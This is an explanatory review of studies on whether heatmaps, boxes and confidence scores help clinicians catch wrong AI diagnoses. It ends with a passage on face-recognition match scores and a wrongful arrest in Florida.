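The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes two of the heatmaps. The standard model's heatmap highlights part of the left lung of a patient with pneumonia. The biased model's heatmap highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae of a patient without pneumonia. The investigators had trained the biased model to predict age and presented its output as the likelihood of pneumonia. Bones tend to become less dense with age, so the model gave high ratings to patients of 80 or older regardless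 of the state of their lungs. Some clinicians diagnosed the second patient with pneumonia.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these heatmaps obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model when they saw them. But to do that, a clinician has to notice that the colour misses the lungs, know that it marks what influenced the rating, and realise that a model can pick up on a patient's age instead of the disease. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of the participants didn't know that patient demographics could bias an AI model. Someone unaware of this might take colour on the bones for a harmless quirk of the software, or assume that the model had detected something subtle there.

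Healthcare Dive reports that the researchers' possible reasons for the result include limited knowledge of AI, a lack of training, and images being a poor way to explain a model. An hour of instruction might fix a lack of knowledge, but if images are the problem, the software would have to state in words that the rating depended on bone density. The experiment can't show which problem was responsible because nobody received training or a written explanation.

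The participants were also younger than average and answered a web survey rather than treating real patients. They were clinicians who decide on treatment, and The Hospitalist notes that other clinicians might understand the heatmaps better. Radiologists are an obvious example because they read X-rays routinely. The models date from 2023 or earlier, but this matters less than usual because the investigators built the biased one to fail. A newer model would need this kind of review less often, though its users might also be less likely to suspect errors.

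### Liking an explanation and catching an error

People's opinions of a heatmap are a poor guide to how well they work with it. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) tested 136 people with an AI that answered questions about short texts. The correct answer was always in the text, and the researchers arranged for the AI to be right half the time.

The heatmaps in this experiment coloured words. Some came from integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's gradients as the input changes step by step from a blank to the real text. Others came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network one layer at a time. A third kind was made without the model, from the words that 40 people in an earlier round thought explained the answer. Other participants saw explanations written by people or by ChatGPT, or no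 explanation.

Participants rated the integrated-gradients heatmaps lowest for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust. Performance didn't differ significantly between the groups, so their ranking may be due to chance. The group with integrated-gradients heatmaps performed best, and the two groups without explanations did better than those with relevance-propagation heatmaps, human-made heatmaps or ChatGPT's explanations.

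The better-supported finding is that individual participants who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with its explanations generally performed better. Pafla and colleagues point out that this may be due to the AI's accuracy. The AI was wrong half the time, so suspicion helped participants by sending them back to the text to find the answer. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same suspicion would have helped much less. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since people who were good at the task would have noticed more mistakes and therefore trusted the AI less.

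Participants did rate explanations of right answers as more helpful and easier to follow than explanations of wrong ones. They apparently noticed some of the errors, though perhaps from the answers themselves. Pafla and colleagues warn of "explanation confirmation bias", in which people judge a heatmap by whether it marks what they already consider relevant. A reader who expects the answer in the second sentence is reassured to see that sentence highlighted, even if the AI took the wrong name from it. If so, the human-made heatmaps, which participants found more helpful than the machine-made ones, would be especially likely to make wrong answers look right.

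In *Advancing Responsible AI with Human-Centered Evaluation*, Kim (2025) reports experiments, first published in 2022, in which people judged whether a model had correctly named the bird in a photograph. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. If correct and incorrect predictions had been equally common, participants would have judged about 53% of them correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

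A bird identifier that mistakes one sparrow for another still bases its prediction on the bird, so the heatmap for the wrong species also highlights the bird. Kim scored Grad-CAM heatmaps with three automatic quality measures, and the scores were high even for heatmaps for wrong labels. Participants who also saw example photographs of the predicted species did better, presumably because they could compare the two birds, but they still tended to believe wrong predictions.

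These figures show overreliance among people who saw heatmaps, but no group saw the predictions alone. Most people can't name many birds, so participants might have believed a bare prediction just as often. Some of Kim's other results come closer to showing that heatmaps act as an authority cue. When the stakes were low, participants wanted a model without explanations to be 5.6 points more accurate than one with Grad-CAM heatmaps before they would choose it, even though the heatmaps had barely helped them recognise errors. Participants also tended to lower their ratings of how well they understood the explanation methods after learning how they had done.

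### A survey of physicians

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 people about AI diagnoses of chest X-rays. They describe the group as physicians, though 15% were medical students and only 12% specialised in radiology. Respondents used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate heatmaps, boxes, written reports, chatbots, four combinations of these, and diagnoses with no explanation.

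| Average rating | Heatmap | Box | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 2.73 | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| Complete | 2.03 | 2.91 | 1.85 |
| Speeds up diagnosis | 2.06 | 3.36 | 2.64 |
| Usable in practice | 2.42 | 3.55 | 2.64 |

Respondents rated heatmaps worse than no explanation on every quality except completeness. They also considered one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each type of explanation. Across all types, half of them trusted the incorrect diagnoses, and heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. Even with the combination that respondents rated best, a box and a written report, 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

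This seems to contradict Pafla's result, since the display that physicians found hardest to understand went with the most mistakes, but neither study is strong enough to establish a link in either direction. Each type of explanation in the survey came with only one false diagnosis, so a single deceptive X-ray could have produced the heatmap's poor result. Wagner and Schlippe also don't compare these results with false diagnoses that came without an explanation. In Gaube's experiment, advice without any heatmap misled many doctors, so a figure of 50% doesn't mean that the displays caused the mistakes. The survey does show that doctors can find a heatmap unclear and still accept the diagnosis above it.

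### Radiologists who turned outputs down

In some studies, experienced readers rejected AI outputs, and a misplaced heatmap may have been one of their reasons. In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists assessed 300 breast lumps, first alone and then, more than two weeks later, with an AI system that provided a probability of cancer, three suggested BI-RADS grades and a heatmap. With the system, they recognised 74.0% of cancers, up from 67.9%, and still classified about 83% of benign lumps correctly.

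Zhong and colleagues describe four disputed cases in detail. In the table, "refused" means that a radiologist kept a first diagnosis that differed from the system's.

| System's output | Was it right? | Radiologists' view of the heatmap | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | No | Wrong region (6 of 8) | 6 of 8 |
| Malignant | Yes | Wrong region (7 of 8) | 7 of 8 |
| Benign | No | Relevant region (8 of 8) | 6 of 8 |
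| Benign | Yes | Relevant region (8 of 8) | 5 of 8 |

The radiologists often rejected the system's outputs about these lumps, but the heatmaps didn't make their rejections more accurate. Across the four cases, they rejected 12 of 16 wrong outputs and 12 of 16 correct ones. In the first row, most of them thought the heatmap highlighted the wrong place, and most rejected the false alarm. Taken alone, this looks like a success for heatmaps, but in the second row they also rejected a correct diagnosis of cancer whose heatmap seemed misplaced.

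In the first two rows, the number who distrusted the heatmap equals the number who refused. If these were the same people, the heatmap may well have influenced them. But most radiologists also refused when they considered the heatmap relevant, so many of them may have preferred their own reading. Four cases chosen from 300 aren't enough to show whether the heatmaps influenced their decisions.

Radiologists also seldom changed a BI-RADS grade when they judged that the heatmap covered less than half of the lump, which hints that they used the heatmaps. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this selectiveness may protect against inappropriate reliance, but it would do so only if outputs with misplaced heatmaps were wrong more often than the others, and they don't report whether this was the case. They describe four further cases in which several radiologists switched to the system's correct diagnosis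 although everyone thought the heatmap marked the wrong region. This conflicts with their statement that every change followed a plausible heatmap, so some of the captions may be mistaken.

The study did not compare AI output with and without a heatmap. The radiologists saw the heatmap, the probability and the grades together, so any of the three could have caused the changes. Pesapane's mammography experiment did make that comparison, and radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often with heatmaps. Despite its limits, the experiment is the best evidence that heatmaps can help experts resist an error.

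A heatmap can also be too vague to use in a dispute. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recognises distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases, in MRI scans. The system combines two networks to sharpen its heatmaps, one for the overall image and one for local detail, but the final grids had only 7 by 7 and 14 by 14 cells. Seven radiologists who knew the disease marked the abnormal areas themselves and commented on the heatmaps. The evaluation found that the heatmaps still fell short on anatomical precision and clinical usefulness.

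The disease usually affects one or two muscle groups in a given slice of the scan, and on some scans blood vessels are as bright as diseased muscle. When a heatmap colours several muscles and a vessel, a radiologist has little to agree or disagree with. Vague heatmaps may at least make experts wary of the system. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews a prostate MRI study in which radiologists' trust fell because the heatmaps located lesions poorly. But neither study shows that radiologists became better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

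### Where physicians look when advice is unsafe

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where doctors looked while they decided whether to follow a recommendation. Nineteen intensive-care physicians treated a mannequin with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a simulated hospital room. They chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed the doses that an AI supposedly recommended, some of them dangerous, and the physicians confirmed or changed their choice.

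The recommendation came with four explanations at once, including the importance of each variable and examples from the training data. None was an image heatmap, so the study provides only indirect evidence about heatmaps. It tests whether people examine an explanation more closely when the advice looks wrong, and heatmaps also depend on people doing this.

The physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, but the study was too small to confirm this difference. The physicians seem to have recognised dangerous advice mostly from the dose and their own knowledge of the patient.

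The physicians didn't simply accept the unsafe doses. Their final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and from the safe ones by only 0.04. For fluid, the average differences were 155 millilitres an hour from the unsafe recommendations and 171 from the safe ones, so this comparison doesn't show more resistance to unsafe fluid doses. These differences also depend on how far each recommendation was from the dose the physician had already chosen.

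Physicians rated the usefulness of the explanations in general at an average of 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of individual explanations were unrelated to how much they looked at them. People might consult a heatmap more than these physicians consulted their explanations, because a diagnosis from an X-ray is harder to check at a glance than a dose, which an intensive-care doctor can compare with doses she has prescribed many times. No eye-tracking result here shows that people do consult heatmaps more.

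### The overall tally

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five studies, made no difference in six (including Jabbour's) and worsened it in two.

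Three studies found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Two of them are also among the five studies in which performance improved, so an explanation can raise overall performance and still make the AI's errors harder to challenge. In two other studies, explanations of wrong advice instead lowered clinicians' trust in the AI.

The tally covers every kind of explanation, from heatmaps to written reasons, so it doesn't show how likely a heatmap in particular is to help. It also excludes studies with fewer than 30 participants, which leaves out small reader studies like Pesapane's. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical work.

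Ud Din and colleagues concentrate on medical images and include small studies. They found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 37 of them with heatmaps or other methods that score parts of the input. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 of the 51 at high risk of bias. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong outputs. Two found that they do, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

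The two successful displays were designed to make clinicians reconsider. The study that found no effect used heatmaps, as did one of the two that found harm. In the latter, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations, and more detail reduced their understanding and diagnostic accuracy. This is evidence against adding more to the screen, but the study didn't isolate the effect of the heatmap.

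In one of the better-designed studies in this review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction plus a heatmap. The prediction accounted for nearly all of the gain, and the heatmap's additional 0.8 points were not statistically significant. In Jabbour's study, too, most of the effect came from the prediction.

These comparisons don't support a general claim that heatmaps make outputs harder to challenge. Kim's and Wagner's studies have the most worrying figures, but they lack the comparison needed to attribute the errors to the heatmaps. The studies that compare the same AI with and without heatmaps mostly found small effects, and Pesapane found a large one in the opposite direction. Radiographers in Rainey's experiment performed differently with heatmaps, and doctors performed differently with boxes on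 chest X-rays, but those displays also involved confidence scores or other changes whose effects need to be separated first.

### When a heatmap exposes an error

A heatmap shows location, so it can expose only errors that relate to location. The table lists four ways a model might reach its output.

| How the model reached its output | Where the colour falls | What a user could notice |
|---|---|---|
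| It took signs of old age for pneumonia | On the bones | Bones can't show that the lungs are infected |
| It took a blood vessel's channel for a fracture | On the dark line | Nothing, since a real fracture would look the same |
| It overlooked a fracture | Elsewhere, or nowhere | The line has no colour, which has several possible explanations |
| It reached a correct diagnosis from an irrelevant feature | Outside the relevant area | The location looks wrong, though the answer is right |

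The heatmap gives a good reason to reject a wrong output only in the first row, and Jabbour's participants saw this kind of heatmap. To benefit from it, a user has to know where the evidence for the disease should be and that models can learn shortcuts. The heatmap must also be precise enough to separate the relevant structure from its neighbours, and it must depend on what the model has learned, which weight-randomisation tests can partly check.

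The fourth row shows why a misplaced heatmap doesn't prove that an output is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its heatmap looks misplaced for 6 of the 20 wrong outputs and 16 of the 80 right ones. A doctor who rejects every output with a misplaced heatmap will reject 22 outputs, 16 of which were right. Of the 78 outputs with plausible heatmaps, 64 are right, so a plausible heatmap should raise her confidence in an output only from 80% to 82%. These numbers are invented, but the chest X-ray networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested showed a similarly weak link between sensible-looking heatmaps and correct findings at most hospitals.

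A heatmap gives a wrong answer the most undeserved support when the user and the AI agree about where to look but disagree about what is there. In the breast ultrasound study, all eight radiologists could see the lump. When the system coloured the right region but wrongly called the lump benign, all eight accepted that it had identified the right area, though most kept their diagnosis of cancer. The colour did not support "benign" over "malignant", because a heatmap for either answer would probably have covered the same spot.

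## Experiments that combine both displays

Software that reads X-rays often shows a percentage and a marked region on the same screen. Together they might persuade people more than either would alone, because the marked region makes a high score look as if it is based on something in the image. They might also distract from each other. Several experiments have shown people both displays, but in most of them we can't tell which one had the effect.

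### Radiographers with an unreliable AI

Rainey and colleagues ran their experiment online in 2021 with 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers. They had trained a convolutional network on about 37,000 X-ray images of shoulders, arms and hands. The network did well on other images from the same collection but badly on examinations from an Australian hospital. Each participant saw three of the Australian examinations, chosen at random.

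Each examination contained at least two images. Participants said whether each image showed an abnormality, then answered again with a Grad-CAM heatmap over it. After the last image, they read a sentence giving the AI's diagnosis for the whole examination and its certainty as a percentage, then gave a final answer. They never learned which answers were right.

| Average accuracy | Unaided | With heatmap | After diagnosis and percentage |
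|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (12 examinations) | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong (9 examinations) | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| AI wrong, students only | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| AI wrong, qualified radiographers only | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell at each step, more for students than for qualified radiographers. This fits the worry that displays make errors harder to challenge, but the changes were statistically significant only for examinations that the AI got right and for examinations with an abnormality.

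In one examination with an abnormality, the AI reported none and gave its certainty as 99.3%. A confidence score can therefore be badly misleading, but this case doesn't show how many people were misled, because about a dozen people judged each examination and Rainey and colleagues didn't analyse the answers by confidence score.

Participants also reported whether each display had changed their mind. After the heatmap, students said yes in 23.5% of responses and radiographers in 14.3%. After the diagnosis and percentage, the figures were 32.7% and 19.3%. These figures don't measure how often participants switched to the AI's answer, because they include cases in which the AI agreed with the participant, and the heatmap responses came before participants had seen the AI's diagnosis.

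### Confusion or deference

The losses at the heatmap stage look more like confusion than deference. Suppose people reverse a share f of their yes/no answers without regard to whether those answers are right. If their accuracy was a, it becomes

$$a' = a + f(1 - 2a)$$

With f at 15%, accuracy of 62.3% would fall to 58.6%, and accuracy of 49.2% would rise to 49.4%. The observed figures were 58.8% and 49.2%. So the heatmap could have produced these averages by making people change about one answer in seven more or less at random. Other patterns of switching could produce them too, but we can explain the averages without assuming that the heatmap drew people towards the AI's mistakes in particular.

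Confusion can still reduce accuracy. In examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount after the heatmap was shown. A radiographer who decides against a fracture before the software gives its answer will have nothing to dispute when that answer is "no fracture".

The final step is harder to interpret because the display changed and participants also went from judging single images to judging the whole examination. The correct answers came from radiology reports on whole examinations, so a participant who correctly saw nothing abnormal on one view of a broken wrist may have been marked wrong. Seeing every view should raise accuracy regardless of the AI's diagnosis.

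Between the heatmap and the final answer, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 1.3 points when it was wrong. If seeing the whole examination helped equally in both cases, the extra views would have raised accuracy by about 6 points. The AI's diagnosis would then have added about 7 points when it was right and taken away about 7 when it was wrong, much more than the 1.3-point drop suggests. The equal gain is only an assumption. Participants answered a question about the whole examination just before they saw the diagnosis, and those answers would have been the right baseline, but the researchers left them out of the analysis.

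The order of the displays never varied, so practice and repeated looking could account for some of the changes. The diagnosis and the percentage appeared in the same sentence, so it's impossible to tell whether the percentage added anything. The researchers didn't calculate beforehand how many participants they needed because they had no comparable studies to base a calculation on.

Participants gave only 92 final answers about wrong diagnoses. Average accuracy varied widely among the nine examinations, with a standard deviation of 31 points, so the overall average of 57.5% has a standard error of about 10 points. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. Pooling all the answers gives a drop in accuracy of 1.5 to 5.5 points when the AI was wrong, depending on which counts are correct.

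Forty of the 94 participants used a mobile phone, and only three used a diagnostic workstation. Unaided accuracy across all examinations was 52.2%, barely better than guessing. People who can hardly see a fracture on a small screen have little reason to stick to their first answer, so qualified staff with proper monitors would probably change their answers less often.

Trust in AI fell during the study, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. Sixteen people had dropped out before the last rating, which may explain part of the fall. The rest of the fall suggests that participants noticed something was wrong even though they weren't given the correct answers, perhaps from the heatmaps or from diagnoses they found implausible. But their growing doubt about the system in general didn't prevent the losses on cases where its diagnosis was wrong.

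### Specialists who kept their own diagnosis

A year after the first experiment, the same group studied more experienced readers. For *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Rainey, Bond and colleagues recruited 12 reporting radiographers, who have extra training that qualifies them to write the formal diagnosis. Each read 18 examinations, with the displays in the same order as before. The researchers took the images from the same collection as the AI's training data, but had not trained the AI on these images.

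When participants had seen an abnormality, they compared its position with the heatmap. In 66 of 144 responses (45.8%), the heatmap covered none of the areas they had identified, and it matched all of them in only 32. But participants disagreed outright with the AI's diagnosis in 23 of 216 responses, so they probably accepted many diagnoses whose heatmaps looked misplaced to them.

Participants' trust correlated more strongly with their agreement with the heatmap (0.58) than with their agreement with the diagnosis (0.37). Trust had almost no relation to whether they would change their mind. They answered yes in two of the 216 responses, "maybe" in 35 and no in the rest.

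Participants changed their minds only twice, but they disagreed outright with the AI only 23 times. If both changes happened in those disagreements, participants switched in 9% of them. The study had no independent correct answers and used the participants' most common answer as the truth, so it can't show whether they were right to keep their answers. Its result is consistent with the difference between students and qualified radiographers in the other experiment, and gives some reason to think that training helps people resist both displays.

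### Boxes, comparison images and a percentage

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a much larger experiment, which Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and their colleagues ran in 2022 and published in 2024. In it, 220 physicians (132 radiologists, the rest internists and emergency physicians) each read eight chest X-rays with advice from an invented AI that the researchers presented as comparable to an expert. Six pieces of advice were right and two were wrong.

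Physicians looked at the X-ray first and opened the advice when they were ready. They could then accept, edit or reject the suggested diagnosis. One group saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the same condition for comparison. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation by hand. Every physician also saw a confidence score, which the researchers picked at random between 65% and 94%.

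| Physicians' accuracy | Box | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly helped more than comparison images when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the 2.5-point gap between them was not statistically significant. If the 429 decisions about wrong advice are treated as independent, the data are compatible with anything from boxes lowering accuracy by about 11 points to raising it by about 6. In one case, as in the radiographer's, the AI called an abnormal X-ray normal. The X-ray showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, and roughly four in five physicians missed it whether they saw boxes or comparison images.

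Every group in Prinster's experiment received both an explanation and a confidence score with the advice, so the experiment can't show whether these displays did harm. Gaube's experiment allows a rough comparison, because Prinster reused its cases and its physicians saw only written advice. Based on the shares of Gaube's physicians who were misled twice or not at all, radiologists were right about 50% of the time when the advice was wrong, and other physicians about 38%. With Prinster's mix of specialties, the average would be about 45%, compared with 25% in Prinster's experiment.

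This difference is large enough to suggest that a score and an explanation together increase deference, but it could have other causes. Prinster's screen had the AI's diagnosis already filled in, and a physician could accept it with one click. The two experiments also recruited different physicians. Only a group that used Prinster's screen with neither display could show whether the displays increased deference.

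### What "simple trust" measures

RSNA quotes Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, as warning that both radiologists and other physicians trusted the AI's diagnosis more quickly when they saw a box, whether or not the diagnosis was right. He bases this on a measure the researchers call simple trust, or "reliance without verification", which divides how far a physician's final diagnosis agrees with the AI's by the seconds spent on the advice. Quick agreement produces a large positive value, quick disagreement a large negative one, and slow decisions of either kind a value near zero.

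Simple trust was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. But this measure divides agreement by time taken, so it can rise when physicians decide faster, even if they accept no more mistakes. For example, if full agreement counts as +100 and full disagreement as −100, physicians who fully agree with wrong advice three times in four and fully disagree otherwise average +50. If they do so with either explanation but take 20 seconds with a box and 24 with a comparison image, simple trust is 50/20, or 2.5, with the box and 50/24, or about 2.1, with the image.

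Those times are close to the real averages under wrong advice, 19.6 and 23.5 seconds. Comparing two X-rays takes longer than looking inside a box, and a physician can verify a diagnosis quickly if the box marks the right place. The measure therefore shows only that physicians reached agreement faster with boxes, not that they skipped a check they would otherwise have made. The accuracy figures don't establish that they accepted more errors, either.

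The effect of the boxes also depended on the confidence score and the physician's expertise, though the evidence is clear only for cases where the advice was correct. Internists and emergency physicians did better with boxes than with comparison images only when the score was at least 80%, and radiologists only when it was below 80%. Prinster's group suggests that less expert physicians are especially swayed by a box shown with a high score, while radiologists are especially sceptical of a comparison image shown with a low one.

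The pictures could also explain this result, because the researchers varied them along with the scores. At high confidence, they drew tighter boxes and chose more typical comparison images. Internists may have benefited from a tighter box and ignored the number next to it. The researchers varied both to imitate a realistic system, so nobody can say how much the percentage itself contributed.

### Adding the displays one at a time

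*Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023) came closer to separating the two displays. Ten radiologists looked for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest X-rays, 81 of which had one. They read the X-rays without AI and with three versions of a commercial AI product's output. The AUROC measures how well they told abnormal X-rays from normal ones.

| Output on the screen | AUROC |
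|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| Text | 0.87 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 |
| Text, confidence score and coloured overlay | 0.80 |

Text alone improved performance, but neither of the fuller displays differed significantly from reading without AI. Any benefit of the advice therefore seems to have disappeared once the score was added. However, the abstract compares each display only with no AI, not text alone with text plus a score. Eight of the ten radiologists Tang and colleagues tested preferred the fullest display.

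If a score made radiologists follow an accurate AI more often, it should have brought them closer to the AI's performance. Distraction is at least as plausible an explanation, since each radiologist had only 25 seconds per X-ray. The AUROC also combines missed nodules with false alarms and doesn't show which mistakes the radiologists took from the AI. The product showed scores and overlays only when it reported a finding, so the study provides little evidence about cases where an AI confidently reports that nothing is there.

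Some products combine the score and the heatmap in one display. Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, used chest X-ray software that colours a finding red at high confidence and blue at low confidence. Five trainee radiologists read 249 X-rays with this heatmap, with a plain outline and a number, and with all of these together.

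The trainees recognised 68.2% of the abnormal X-rays with the outline and number, 70.3% with the heatmap and 71.5% with the combination. They cleared about 89% of the normal ones with each display. The software alone recognised 84.6% of the abnormal X-rays but cleared only 70.1% of the normal ones, raising 26 false alarms among 87 normal X-rays. The average trainee raised fewer than ten, so must have rejected at least 16 of the software's false alarms, even when shown both the heatmap and the number.

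They also rejected many correct findings, and their overall accuracy was about the same as the software's. This is good evidence that combined displays don't make people accept whatever the software marks. It would be harder to overrule the software when it misses an abnormality, though, because there is no mark to check.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, added displays in a fixed order. At each stage, 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, diagnosed ten breast ultrasound images. They first worked without AI help, then saw the AI's diagnosis, then the probability of each possible diagnosis, and then the suspected location of the tumour. In the final stage, they also saw which parts of the marked location were more certain.

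Clinicians trusted and agreed with a diagnosis slightly more when it came with a confidence score of 90% or more than when it had no score, but neither difference was statistically significant. Scores below 90% did reduce trust and agreement, and clinicians took longer over those images. These detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that high confidence scores substantially increased trust and led to overreliance.

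Rezaeian and colleagues report that accuracy was 1.5 points lower with high confidence scores, which was significant, and 8.7 points lower with low scores, which was far from significant. At least one of these figures is probably wrong, because such a large difference in precision is hard to explain. Even a real drop wouldn't establish overreliance, because the researchers didn't count how often clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses. The clearest result is that a low score makes people more careful, which agrees with the experiments on scores alone.

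### Newer studies with a recorded first answer

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tracked people's answers and confidence over three stages. Average confidence was 3.66 when they worked alone, 3.61 after they saw the AI's prediction and 3.81 after they saw an explanation. They were no more accurate after the explanation than after the prediction. The explanation may not have caused the rise in confidence, since a third look at the same case might have raised it anyway.

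Each extra point of initial confidence lowered people's odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. An experiment that compares displays therefore needs to record people's initial confidence as well as their answers.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes a procedure in which participants diagnose a knee X-ray and rate their confidence, see the AI's output, and then give a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating. The AI's prediction, confidence score and Grad-CAM heatmap all appear at once, so a change of mind could be a response to any of them.

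The score in that study also uses an unusual scale. If the model gives an abnormality a probability p, the screen shows |2p − 1| as a percentage. A probability of 75% appears as 50%, and one of 95% appears as 90%. On the more common scale, 50% would mean that two diagnoses were equally likely. Two experiments can therefore show the same percentage for outputs with very different chances of being right.

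In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with an uncertainty score on the screen and agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The score didn't prevent overreliance, but it may have reduced or increased it, because the study had no comparison group.

### An experiment that would separate the displays

To find out what each display does, researchers would have to test them separately and together. One group would see only the AI's answer, one the answer with a score, one the answer with a heatmap, and one the answer with both. Participants would record their own diagnosis before the software randomly assigned a display, so the display couldn't influence which cases became conflict cases. The AI's answer for each X-ray would be the same in every group.

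An invented set of results shows what this would add. These are switch rates in conflict cases where the AI is wrong.

| | No heatmap | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 30% | 28% |
| Score | 38% | 50% |

The score alone adds 8 points and the heatmap alone removes 2. If the effects simply added up, the group with both would switch in 36% of cases. It switches in 50%, so the combination adds another 14 points:

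$$(50 - 28) - (38 - 30) = 14$$

In this example, a heatmap would seem harmless if researchers tested it without a score, but would do considerable harm when shown next to one. Jabbour's clinicians saw ratings in both groups, so her study corresponds to the bottom row. Zhang and colleagues tested scores and charts of feature contributions in separate groups, but not together. Researchers would also need a matching table for cases where the AI is right, to tell better judgement from mere compliance.

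The heatmap would have to appear with the AI's answer, rather than before it as in Rainey's experiment. Its colours couldn't represent the confidence score, as they do in the software that Hong tested, and its precision couldn't vary with the score, as it did in Prinster's experiment. The cases would have to include confident outputs of "no fracture" as well as false alarms.

Such an experiment would be large but feasible. If people switch to wrong answers about a third of the time, an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point average effect of either display would require roughly 180 conflict cases with wrong outputs in each of the four groups, or 720 in all. Detecting a ten-point effect of the combination, beyond the separate effects, would require nearly 3,000. Both numbers would be higher still because answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. Rainey's 94 participants gave 92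 final answers about wrong diagnoses, and only some of those were conflict cases.

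## Wrongful arrests and other cases from systems in use

Wrong answers had little consequence for participants in these experiments, but when police act on a face recognition score, an innocent person can go to jail. Wrongful arrests are also among the best-documented cases of people following a machine's score despite contrary evidence, because arrests leave sworn statements, body-camera recordings and sometimes lawsuits.

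### What a face recognition score measures

Police who have a picture of an unknown suspect, called a probe image, can search for the face in a database of mugshots and driving licence photos. The software turns each face into a template, which is a list of numbers, and calculates how similar the probe's template is to each stored one. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

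$$s = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Real templates are long, but two short ones, (3, 4) and (4, 3), have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, which software could display as 96%. This number measures resemblance, although people sometimes call it a confidence score. The calculation doesn't take into account how often two photographs with that similarity show the same person. Photographs of two brothers might score higher than two photographs of one man taken in different light.

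The chance that a match is right depends heavily on the size of the search. Suppose the software compares a probe image with 10 million faces, one per person, and wrongly reports a match once in every million comparisons. The search will produce about ten false matches and at most one true one, so a given match is right at most about 9% of the time. In general, the expected share of matches that are right is

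$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + Nf}$$

where π is the chance that the suspect is in the database, t is the chance that the software finds him if he is, N is the number of faces and f is the rate of false matches. If there is only an even chance that the suspect is in the database, the share falls below 5%. With a stricter cut-off that allowed one false match per 100 million comparisons, it could be as high as 91%. A score of 93% might accompany a match in any of these searches.

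A casino that checks visitors against a short list of barred people has a similar problem because it runs so many searches. Checking 5,000 visitors a day against 1,000 barred people takes 5 million comparisons. At one false match per million comparisons, guards would stop about five innocent visitors every day.

### A "93% match" in Florida

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* calls him Richard and dates the arrest to 2023, but court papers say Robert and August 2024. He sued in June 2026 with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed that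 July, gives the most detailed account, but its claims are Dillon's allegations, not court findings.

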